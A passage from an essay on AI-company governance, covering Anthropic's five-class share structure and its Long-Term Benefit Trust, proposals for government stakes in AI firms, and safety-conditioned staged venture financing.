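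The way the directors lost suggests that they had too little power, even if they also had too much. The agreement of 2000 gave them authority over brand integrity and gave Unilever authority over commercial matters, but a decision about who may sell the product involves both. The directors announced their policy early, which gave Unilever time to use its commercial authority to make the policy impossible. A golden share for AI safety could fail in the same way if its holder could block the release of a model but could not stop the company from licensing it to somebody else.

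### Guardians who do too much

Most critics of alignment stewards, including Weiss, expect stewards to do too little because they depend on the people who supply money and talent. Fried and Reiter agree that this could happen but argue that stewards may also do too much. They call stewards "self-appointed mission guardians" because the existing guardians choose the new ones.

Fried and Reiter argue that guardians lack the discipline an ordinary board faces. Shareholders can replace ordinary directors, whose pay often rises with the share price. But investors cannot vote guardians out, and nobody can design a bonus for benefiting humanity, because there is no agreed way to measure it. A guardian can therefore cost investors a fortune and also set back the mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They don't count it as a failure when guardians cost investors money but advance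 the mission, since that is what guardians are for. In Weiss's terms, they are worried about competence costs.

Fried and Reiter find two kinds of trouble at both Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. At OpenAI, the attempt to remove Altman in 2023 nearly wiped out the investors, and the researchers who seemed to care most about safety eventually left to start companies that could compete with it.

The OpenAI half of this evidence is open to dispute. The directors can have defeated their own mission only if they were acting for it, and Fried and Reiter say only that they apparently were, at least in part. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an independent review attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety. OpenAI's board commissioned that review after Altman returned, so it isn't conclusive. Trust and safety also overlap, because directors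 responsible for safety have a safety problem if they can't believe what the chief executive tells them. Still, any board might dismiss a chief executive it doesn't trust, and handle it badly, whether or not it has a mission to protect. It's also unclear whether the researchers who left harmed the cause of safe AI, since that depends on what their new companies build.

That leaves Ben & Jerry's as the one clear case, and there are reasons not to rely on it too heavily. Fried and Reiter count only companies whose mission conflicted sharply with investors' interests from the start, and they know of three: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI did not really choose its guardians, because it started as a nonprofit and already had them.

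The public record is also biased towards failure. When a guardian succeeds, Unilever drops a plan after a difficult phone call and nobody outside hears about it. This may have happened many times at Ben & Jerry's between 2000 and 2021, and those years belong in the record as much as the year the arrangement broke down. Fried also discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

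The paper claims less about the effects on society than its title might suggest. Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could be a major threat to humanity, but they say they do not know whether OpenAI's guardians are good for the public on balance. Their firmest predictions are about investors. They expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove, and they warn regulators not to count on companies doing so. They also think guardians at one or two companies would achieve little while competitors have none.

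What I'd call the surviving core of the argument is small but useful.

A steward can leave the mission worse off by acting than by doing nothing, and the risk is greatest when it makes a dramatic public move that it lacks the power to complete. This describes Ben & Jerry's in 2021 well, and OpenAI in 2023 on almost any reading of the directors' motives.

### When mission and profit agree

Charitable bodies have controlled other large businesses without this kind of trouble. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, and a trust that supports a school for poor children controls the American chocolate maker Hershey. Both companies have outside shareholders. Fried and Reiter leave them out of their count because the controlling bodies want nearly the same things as investors. If Hershey sells more chocolate, both the school and the shareholders get more money. Bodies with a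 mission also control Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which avoid the conflict because they have no outside investors.

This limits how much an AI company can learn from them. A foundation that oversees a successful drug company for decades is good evidence that people with no personal stake can supervise a complicated business, which bears on Weiss's doubts about competence. It is little evidence that they would give up a large profit for the public's sake, because their mission seldom requires it. An AI safety steward is there for the cases where protecting the public does require it.

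Copying the financial side of these arrangements could be harmful, because a foundation that depends on a company's dividends has a reason to oppose an expensive delay. Anthropic's trust has no such income, so Anthropic is a better test of whether a steward will put safety before profit, though the test has been very short so far.

### Five classes of Anthropic stock

Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026. It announced on 20 November that the offering had closed, with 1.127 billion shares sold to the public at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of stock in a private sale. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the two sales after fees.

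Anthropic divides votes and profits among five classes of common stock, an arrangement its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven | None |
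| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| A | The public and other ordinary stockholders | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |

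Class T is effectively a golden share. Class F looks similar on paper, but its holders, the co-founders, also have a large financial interest in the company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each co-founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares. Each of those stakes is worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Class F lets them do so without losing their majority.

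In its filing, quoted in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic justifies the founders' share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) likens the arrangement to one at the software company Palantir. Founder control is common among companies going public. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Investors are therefore used to something like Class F, but Class T is new to them. Because they bought the two together, we can't tell from the price how much the trust alone deterred them. A sought-after company can still raise an enormous sum with a steward in place, but an ordinary startup can infer very little from this.

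Class N shares address one problem from Anthropic's earlier years, when it depended on investors who were also its suppliers. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, and neither can vote those shares on general matters. The shares convert to Class A if the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. Suppliers still have influence through their contracts, which govern when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due in the year after September 2026, but the offering alone raised more than that, so a threat to withhold money should have little force for now.

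Anthropic also put about 5% of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund as non-voting Class N shares. The fund can give to charities or support the company's mission in other ways, but it doesn't increase the trust's power over the board.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The trustees mostly control the trust's membership. They choose their successors by majority vote and can renew their own one-year terms without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its co-founders. This gives the founders a chance to object before an appointment is final, but not a veto. Zinner also notes that one of the trust's four board seats carries an additional approval requirement. If someone else must approve that choice, the trust can freely choose only three of the seven directors.

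The more important limit is the stockholders' failsafe, which Fried and Reiter call a kill switch. Its full details were still not public when they wrote in May 2026. They think it may be why Anthropic has avoided the trouble at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. The failsafe protects investors from a steward who overreaches, but it also makes the steward more likely to do too little. Fortune (2026) summarized them as preferring Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, although Anthropic had not resolved the underlying tension either.

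*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found that before the flotation, Anthropic's charter as it stood in September 2026 gave other stockholders no way to override the trust. Class T stock could become ordinary stock only if the trust and a supermajority of several other classes consented. The post concluded that the failsafe allowing stockholders to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the trust can choose. The post called on Anthropic to publish both agreements.

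After the flotation, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement. Outside investors can no longer win a general vote against the founders, however many Class A shares they buy. Fried and Reiter explained the kill switch as protection for investors, but if Mowshowitz is right, it now mainly protects insiders. Founders and staff at OpenAI defeated its board in November 2023, but they had to threaten to leave. Their counterparts at Anthropic would have a lawful way to get the same result while keeping their jobs.

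That also alters an older objection. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust could now quite plausibly defy the public stockholders. Whether it could defy the founders is much less certain and depends on how large a majority of employees would have to side with them.

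### A disagreement over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model. The founders want to release it next week because a competitor is about to release an equally capable one. The trustees think the safety tests weren't thorough enough and want three months to run better ones.

The trustees can act only if they learn of the company's plans in time. According to loops, the earlier charter entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. But when a company releases a model through its own service, customers send questions and receive answers while the model stays on the company's computers. A right to notice of transfers may not cover such a release.

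Even if they know, the trustees cannot order a delay. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, according to the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions, under terms Anthropic had not disclosed. For an ordinary release, the visible way to block it is through the directors.

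So the trustees need the four directors they elected to raise the matter. A release might not otherwise come before the board. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such a question. The directors could insist on considering it, since Delaware law puts a company's business under the board's direction. But they would have to decide for themselves, because their fiduciary duties don't let them simply follow the trust's instructions.

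If all four directors agree with the trustees, they outvote the other three and the release is delayed. If one of the four sides with the founders, the release goes ahead by four votes to three. The trust could replace that director, but by then the model might already be in use.

A vacancy can deprive the trust of its board majority, just as a defecting director can. Trust-appointed directors became a majority in April 2026, but one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trust had still not filled his seat by early October. During those months, its appointees were three of the six directors, and the charter let the chief executive break a tie. If the board had split evenly over the hypothetical release, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter, provided he had no conflict of interest.

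Suppose the seat is full and the founders lose a four-to-three vote over a three-month delay for extra testing. Their 50.1% gives them no power over the trust's directors, because Class F doesn't vote on those seats. They could accept the delay. They could ask the employees to help them overrule the trust, but they would have to explain to a safety-minded staff why the delay was intolerable. Or they could threaten to resign, as Altman's allies did. Accepting the delay looks like by far the least damaging choice. The founders would have far more reason to fight a decision to dismiss Dario Amodei or abandon a whole line of research.

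The structure works much better when the founders and the trustees agree. If public stockholders want a quick release and the founders want to wait, the stockholders can do almost nothing. According to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. Founders who keep their original concern about safety are therefore very well protected from the market, but if they change their minds, only the trust is left to resist them.

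### When the founders leave

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share expires once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date, so Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone.

The board will then divide into three groups of similar size, with directors serving three-year terms and one group up for election each year. Companies once used this arrangement widely to slow hostile takeovers, since a buyer needs more than one annual election to replace most of the board. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that Class T goes away or that someone with no commitment to the mission gets hold of it. In either case, directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit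 provisions. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reports. But a public benefit duty is weak protection without a steward to enforce it, for the same reasons that the PBC form is weak on its own.

In the long run, much depends on who the trustees are. Frazier calls the choice of five people for such a role "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which might keep the mission intact or might make the trustees less independent than they look.

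Giving the trust power is also a bet on its trustees' competence. According to the registration statement, they should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. When Anthropic filed it, four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. These experienced people would probably notice a badly run company, and Stubbs at least is used to judging technical evidence. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety, which is why Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Paul Christiano, the early trustee who had that background, joined the board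 of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026.

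## Should the government hold a share in AI companies?

A government could hold the sort of power that Anthropic gives to its trust. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, whereas voters can replace a government, and no investor can cut off a government's funding. By the summer of 2026, President Donald Trump, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman had all spoken in favour of a public stake in AI companies. They meant different things by it, and some versions would have almost no effect on safety.

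### Three kinds of stake

A golden share would give the government only vetoes, a non-voting stake would give it only a share of the profits, and ordinary shares would give it both votes and a share of the profits.

In the earlier golden share example, the investor earned 12 from releasing a product without a safety feature and 8 from releasing it with the feature. If a public fund takes a fifth of the profits, the investor earns 9.6 or 6.4 and still prefers the unsafe release. If the fund takes half, the investor earns 6 or 4 and the preference is the same. A proportional share of profits reduces the return on every option without changing which is most profitable, whereas a veto removes the unsafe option.

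| Government's stake | Investor's return, unsafe release | Investor's return, safe release | Could it change what the company builds? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto, no profits | Blocked | 8 | Yes, for decisions on the veto list |
| A fifth of profits, no votes | 9.6 | 6.4 | Hardly |
| Half the shares, with votes | 6, unless the government blocks it | 4 | Yes, if the government has enough votes and wants to use them |

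Some real stakes fall between these types. The Trump administration, for example, took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel in 2025 (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*). The shares are ordinary, but the government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so in practice it has little beyond a claim on Intel's value.

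### What governments have done with their vetoes

Many European governments kept golden shares in the companies they privatized, and the European Court of Justice struck down many of these shares. EU law protects the free movement of capital, and a government veto can deter investors from other member states. Between 2002 and 2007, the court ruled against Portugal, France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and Germany. Britain's share in the airport company BAA required government consent before BAA could sell certain airports and stopped anyone else from holding more than 15% of the votes. France required investors to get a minister's approval before their holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine passed certain thresholds, but gave no precise criteria for refusing.

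Belgium won its case in 2002, the same day France lost. Its golden shares in two gas companies let a minister oppose decisions about strategic assets, such as pipelines, if they threatened the country's energy supply. The minister had to meet a short deadline and give reasons, and the companies could appeal to a court.

A government veto over AI releases could follow the Belgian pattern, with a list of the decisions it covers, a few weeks for officials to object and a right of appeal. These limits would make the veto harder to misuse, but a few weeks may be too short to test a new model thoroughly, and judges may know no more about AI than the minister does. The court's rulings on golden shares bind only EU members. They concerned investors' freedom, so the court had no reason to ask whether the shares led companies to make better decisions.

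The US government got its best-known golden share in June 2025, as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) describes it as a veto over plant shutdowns and certain other business decisions. Those include moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, shifting production or jobs abroad, and cutting promised investment. The share pays no dividends, and while Trump is in office, he or someone he designates exercises its powers.

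According to R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, the administration soon invoked the share to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. So a government veto can make an owner accept an unwanted cost. But Nippon Steel had just paid about $15 billion for mills it could not move, so it had little choice but to comply. A veto may have less force over an AI company, whose most valuable staff can leave within weeks. The vetoes also reflect one administration's priorities, mainly jobs and domestic production. A president negotiating with an AI company might ask for similar vetoes and leave out safety.

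China's government holds "special management shares" in several internet companies, usually about 1% of an important subsidiary. In 2021 a state-backed entity bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and took one of its three board seats. A similar stake in a subsidiary of the social network Weibo came with a director and a veto over some decisions about content and financing. These shares give the state a say in what the companies publish, but it's hard to tell how much they add, because the state can also fine the companies or shut down their services.

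The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had both government and private venture funding. The government invested first in 71% of cases, which may have encouraged private investors to follow. Government investments in Chinese AI firms often come with decision-making rights, so private investors evidently tolerate such rights in some cases. But the order of investment doesn't prove that government money attracted private money, since officials may have picked companies that private funds would have backed anyway. The finding also doesn't show whether the government's rights made any company safer.

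### Three American proposals

The idea of a public stake in OpenAI came partly from OpenAI. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, a June 2026 article by Deutscher, relays a CNBC report that the White House had been discussing the idea with Altman for more than a year. OpenAI would donate shares to finance an investment fund for the public. In April 2026, OpenAI had proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and in companies using AI, and might pay its returns to American households.

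Trump confirmed the talks on 5 June, telling reporters about concepts "where the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies". Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) describes the stakes under discussion as voluntary. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the government 5% of its stock, worth $42.6 billion at its latest valuation. Other AI developers might do the same, but Tom's Hardware found no sign that Google, Meta or Anthropic would take part. None of these reports mentions a safety veto, and the public purpose of the shares was to pay dividends.

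The 5% report came just after the government had shown that it could slow AI companies without owning any of them. CTV News reports that OpenAI delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 in late June at the administration's request. Days earlier, Anthropic had suspended access to its most advanced models because the government had ordered it to keep the technology from foreign nationals. The government lifted its curbs on Anthropic within days of OpenAI's delay. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* suggested that Altman might be seeking Trump's friendship or government contracts. OpenAI had raised the idea of a government stake long before the June restrictions, but the restrictions gave every AI company a reason to want the government's goodwill.

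Sanders wanted the public to get votes in AI companies as well as money from them. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would make large AI companies hand over half their stock, and a public commission would vote the shares. Altman met Sanders in June and told him he supported public equity but could not support 50%, according to Cappelletti and Kim.

Neither approach had made much progress by late 2026. Trump ordered a plan for a national wealth fund in February 2025, but Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) notes that no fund existed by June 2026. The Congressional Research Service wrote on 28 August that, as of July, the White House had released no details of its AI talks. Deutscher adds that the 5% plan might need congressional approval. Sanders introduced his bill on 18 June, and BillTrack50's *American A.I.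 Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists its referral to the Senate Finance Committee that day as the last action. Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. When Anthropic went public in November, it created no special class of stock for the government.

### Why sharing the gains doesn't make AI safer

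Companies could also share their profits without giving anyone stock. Under the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, an AI company would promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, with the threshold set as a share of world output. If a company promised a fifth of its profits above 1% of world output, it would owe nothing until it earned roughly $1.2 trillion in a year, which no company has ever done. Signing therefore costs a startup little, and investors have much less reason to object to it than to an ordinary profit cap.

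For the same reason, the clause would rarely affect a decision about safety. The company pays nothing below the threshold and still keeps most of each extra dollar above it. A steeper clause would have more effect. If the investor in the example had to give away half of everything above 8, an unsafe release would earn 10 and a safe one 8, so the advantage of the unsafe release would fall from 4 to 2. Giving away everything above 8 would remove the advantage, but that would be a profit cap, which is difficult to set at the right level. A steep clause might also slow a race between companies by reducing the winner's profits, provided the main competitors all signed.

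A public wealth fund changes the government's incentives more than the company's. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), Nathan Sanders (a data scientist, not the senator) and Schneier argue that a government with AI shares would want to remove regulations and promote AI even where it was unsuitable. They point out that if the chipmaker Nvidia doubled in value, the fund's holding would too, and its managers would support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They add that Norway's wealth fund does not seem to have made oil companies greener, and that the country's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy.

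Senator Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. If the government delayed new models for safety reasons and the fund lost a tenth of its value, each person would receive about $100 less. People would notice the smaller payment but not any accident the delay prevented, which would put pressure on the government to avoid such delays.

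Sanders and Schneier would rather tax AI companies, for example on the energy their data centres use, and have governments build their own AI models. But a government that taxes an industry also profits from its growth. The federal government already takes 21 cents in tax from each extra dollar of corporate profit. The 5% stake in OpenAI's proposal would give it a claim on about 4 of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of about 25. The 50% stake in the Sanders bill would bring the total to about 60. OpenAI's proposal would therefore add little to the government's existing incentive, while the Sanders bill would add a lot. Norway's dependence on oil comes partly from heavy taxes on oil profits, so it counts against taxing AI companies too.

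A better reply to the worry about growth is that the people who receive a public dividend would also suffer much of the harm from a disaster, whereas most of the harm from private investors' decisions falls on others. A government that weighed the dividend against that harm would be more careful than an ordinary shareholder, but it might give a distant and uncertain danger less weight than next year's payments. A golden share with no claim on profits would not add to this problem, which is a good reason to keep the government's veto separate from any fund.

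### What half the votes would do

The Sanders bill is the only one of the three American proposals that would clearly give the public power over what companies build. It applies to companies with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robotics. For model developers, it counts only models trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, a threshold the Treasury would adjust each year as training methods improved. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue 100 new ones and give them to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. Existing owners would keep all their shares but own half as much of the company as before.

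A seven-member commission would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Its directors could pursue these goals at shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for doing so. That would remove the doubt about whether a director's duties to the company override a safety commitment, a doubt that applies to golden shares in Delaware.

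Even with half the votes, the commission could not give orders on its own. In his op-ed, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders says the government would have equal representation on each company's board and could block harmful decisions. But a tied board can neither approve a release nor forbid one, so if managers already have the authority to release models, they could go ahead. To block major releases, the commission would first need a rule that they require the board's approval. It might get that rule by refusing to support a merger or a charter change that the other owners wanted.

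The bill could also weaken an existing steward, Anthropic's trust. Because the bill takes half of every class of stock, apparently including the trust's Class T, the commission would get a second Class T share. The trust could then no longer fill its board seats without the commission's agreement, and the two bodies, both meant to protect the public, could end up blocking each other's candidates.

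Public ownership across the whole industry would give the government influence over every large American AI company, which a trust inside one company cannot do. In November 2023, OpenAI's staff could threaten to move to Microsoft. Under the bill, the government would be represented on the board of any large American AI company they moved to. The commission could in principle slow all of these companies at once, so that none lost ground to the others, although foreign rivals could carry on.

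The bill largely removes this advantage. It bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" how they compete, which would probably include a joint delay of new models. The American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when all the government's directors have the same goals. If the ban can't be enforced, the commission might manage a joint slowdown, but it might also dampen ordinary competition over price and quality. Congress could instead write a narrow exception for safety measures.

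Investors would keep some power to resist the commission because the companies, unlike the commission, would need their money. Treasury would pay nothing for its shares, and the bill forbids using the fund to rescue a failing AI company. An investor could then threaten to let a company close, and the commission, which must also protect solvency, might give way. A government that wanted to withstand such threats would have to be ready to lend to the company or buy its products.

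The law would affect startups before they reached $200 million in sales. A venture capital firm that owned 20% of a startup would know that its stake would fall to 10% if the company succeeded. If the company were worth $10 billion, the firm would lose $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service notes that the companies and their shareholders might also challenge the law's constitutionality.

### Who would use the power, and for what?

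Supporters of public stakes want the people who make decisions about AI to be accountable to voters. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Accountability to voters is an advantage over a private trust, but it works slowly, through elections in which voters also weigh many other issues, and whoever is in office holds the power in the meantime.

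Political misuse is a serious danger. The American Action Forum expects companies to use a government director to win contracts or keep out new competitors, and thinks other directors might change their votes for fear of retaliation. R Street worries that a government shareholder could influence what chatbots tell millions of users about politics. That fear is reasonable, since the Chinese government's shares in companies give it a veto over content. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, also warned against nationalization and called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

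The bill includes several limits on political control of the commission. The president could dismiss commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or misconduct. No more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to one party, and the commission would publish its votes every quarter. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House would supply all the lists of candidates, though for five seats they must consult senior members of both parties. Sanders's office says Congress would supply a bipartisan list, but if one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, its leaders would pick every candidate. The Supreme Court has also weakened protections against dismissal in recent years, so a president might be able to remove commissioners who disagreed.

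A narrower power would be harder to abuse. A golden share limited to large training runs and releases would give officials no say over a chatbot's political answers. They could still use a safety objection as a pretext, for example to punish a company that had criticized the president, but if they had to defend each veto in court, a judge could ask for the evidence.

R Street makes a broader historical argument that government ownership of technology companies reliably brings stagnation and cronyism. It gives three main cases. Deutsche Telekom, in which the German state kept a large stake after privatization in 1996, protected its copper network while other countries moved ahead with broadband. At Airbus, France and Germany argued over which country's workers would bear the job cuts after production of the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind. In 2015 the French state spent about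 $1.3 billion to raise its stake in the carmaker Renault from 15% to almost 20%. It used the extra votes to defeat a proposal to keep one vote per share, which would have denied the state the double votes that French law gives to long-term shareholders.

R Street calls partial equity stakes "golden shares", but in all three cases the state held ordinary shares. The cases are therefore better evidence about the Sanders bill than about a share that carries a veto but no right to profits, and even on the bill the evidence is mixed. Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing, as R Street acknowledges, and a telephone company has a reason to protect a profitable copper network whoever owns it. The Renault case shows that a determined government can prevail over other shareholders. A safety steward needs that ability, although France used it to protect its own influence. All three cases also concern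 efficiency and commercial freedom, and some loss of speed may be acceptable if it prevents a disaster.

Governments may also lack the knowledge to use their power well. According to the official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, one commissioner would have expertise in AI safety, but the bill itself requires only experience in developing, deploying or governing AI systems. Nobody who had worked for a large AI company in the previous two years could serve. In Weiss's terms, that rule lowers conflict costs but may raise competence costs, because the field changes every few months. The commission could hire specialists, but the bill limits their pay to a federal scale far below what AI companies offer.

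Officials know some things that a company's directors don't. Intelligence agencies may have evidence that foreign spies are trying to steal a model or that a terrorist group is looking for help with a biological weapon. A director appointed by the government could connect such warnings with the company's test results. Without a board seat, the government could still share its warnings with a few executives who have security clearance, and a law could require companies to hand over test results. A board seat helps most when officials don't yet know what to ask for, because directors hear about plans early.

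None of this strictly requires the government to own stock. The administration got GPT-5.6 delayed with a request, and a legislature could pass a law requiring companies to have publicly appointed directors. A golden share would be most useful where there is no such law, because a government can negotiate one with a single company in return for money or approval of a merger. But the company's rivals could still release whatever they liked.

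## Can investors release money in stages, on safety conditions?

Investors can attach conditions to their money without holding a special share. Venture capital firms already do this each time a startup seeks more funding. They usually require growth, but they could also require a safety test.

### Why investors pay in instalments

The first purpose of staged financing is to let investors stop early. Suppose a startup needs $50 million to build a product, and has an even chance of discovering, after spending the first $10 million, that the product can't work. An investor who pays everything at the start may lose all $50 million if the founders keep spending, while one who pays $10 million and then decides about the rest can stop there and lose only that amount.

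Staging also gives investors power over the founders. Weiss draws here on the venture capital scholars William Sahlman and Ronald Gilson. Sahlman called staging "the key to the relationship between the entrepreneur and the venture capitalist". A startup with eighteen months of cash can look for other backers if an investor makes an unwelcome demand, but one with six weeks of cash probably can't. The investor in Weiss's table used this power to rush out a less safe product, but an investor who cared about safety could use it to delay one.

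Investors stage their money in two ways. Usually they fund one round and promise nothing about the next, so they can refuse for any reason. Sometimes they commit the whole sum but divide it into tranches, and must pay each one when the startup meets a stated condition. Biotechnology investors often do this, paying a second tranche, for instance, once a drug has succeeded in a clinical trial. A safety condition works better with a committed tranche, because founders have little reason to spend money meeting the condition if the investor may refuse to pay anyway.

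### Building a safety tranche

A startup might raise $100 million, half at closing and half when its next model is ready for release. To make the second half depend on safety, its lawyers have to settle what the condition is, who checks it, how the money is transferred, what happens if the condition isn't met, and who resolves disputes.

The condition has to be something an outsider can check, because nobody can certify that a model is "safe" in general. For example, the startup might have to let an outside team use an agreed method to test whether the model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, or protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to an agreed level of security. The money has to fall due before the model's release, because if the condition is checked only after launch, investors can punish harm but not prevent it. Testing methods go out of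 date quickly, so the contract could let the evaluator update the method, within a fixed limit on what the startup has to spend.

A startup would pick a lenient evaluator, and an investor who might want to back out would pick a harsh one. They should therefore choose the evaluator together at closing, before either knows how the model will perform, and set aside the fee then. Neither should be able to dismiss the evaluator without the other's consent.

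The investor should pay the $50 million to an escrow agent, a neutral party who releases it to the startup when the evaluator issues a certificate. This protects the startup from an investor who has lost interest for commercial reasons and would like it to fail the test. If the agent can't pay without the certificate, escrow also protects the public from an investor who would rather waive the condition and profit from an early launch.

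Investors could pay some of the money directly to testers and security contractors. The chipmaker Broadcom has a comparable arrangement with Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom committed $42 billion that can only cover rent on equipment it leases to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can never draw the money as cash. Earmarking achieves less than it seems to, though, because if a startup was going to spend $5 million on testing anyway, a $5 million testing grant frees its own money for something else.

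A startup that fails the safety test needs time and money to fix the problem. Without them, it may cut its safety staff to save cash, or turn to an investor who sets no safety conditions. The contract could allow ninety days for repairs and a second test, and release perhaps $5 million of the tranche in the meantime to cover wages and the repairs. If this interim payment is too large, the startup will have little incentive to pass the first time.

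Courts are too slow for a startup that is running out of cash, so the contract should send disputes about the result to a named technical expert, who makes a binding decision within a few weeks. The contract also needs an end date. Amazon's promise to invest a further $35 billion in OpenAI, for instance, lapses if Amazon has not invested the money by 31 December 2028, according to the filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. An end date gives an investor who wants to back out a reason to prolong a dispute, so the contract should pause the deadline while the expert decides.

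### When would a startup comply?

A startup that skips its precautions saves their cost, c. It then faces a probability p that the evaluator detects the failure, and if that happens it loses L, the damage from not getting the tranche. A startup that cares only about money will comply when

c ≤ p × L

L is how much worse off the startup would be without the tranche, not the size of the tranche, so it depends on what other investors would offer. Suppose precautions cost $5 million and the evaluator catches half of all failures. If losing the tranche would cost the startup $20 million, the expected penalty is $10 million and complying is cheaper. But if rival investors would replace the $50 million on terms only 10% worse, L is $5 million and the expected penalty is $2.5 million, so the startup skips the precautions.

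| Situation (precautions cost $5 million) | p | L | Expected penalty for skipping them | Does the startup comply? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement money is hard to find | 0.5 | $20m | $10m | Yes |
| Same, but the evaluator misses most failures | 0.2 | $20m | $4m | No |
| Same as the first row, but the startup expects the investor to waive half of all failures | 0.5 | $20m | $5m | Only just |
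| Rivals offer $50m on terms 10% worse | 0.5 | $5m | $2.5m | No |
| Same, with an evaluator who catches everything | 1 | $5m | $5m | Only just |

When investors compete, even perfect testing is barely enough to make a startup comply with safety conditions. If testing detected violations half the time, the startup would comply only if funding from another investor were at least 20% worse.

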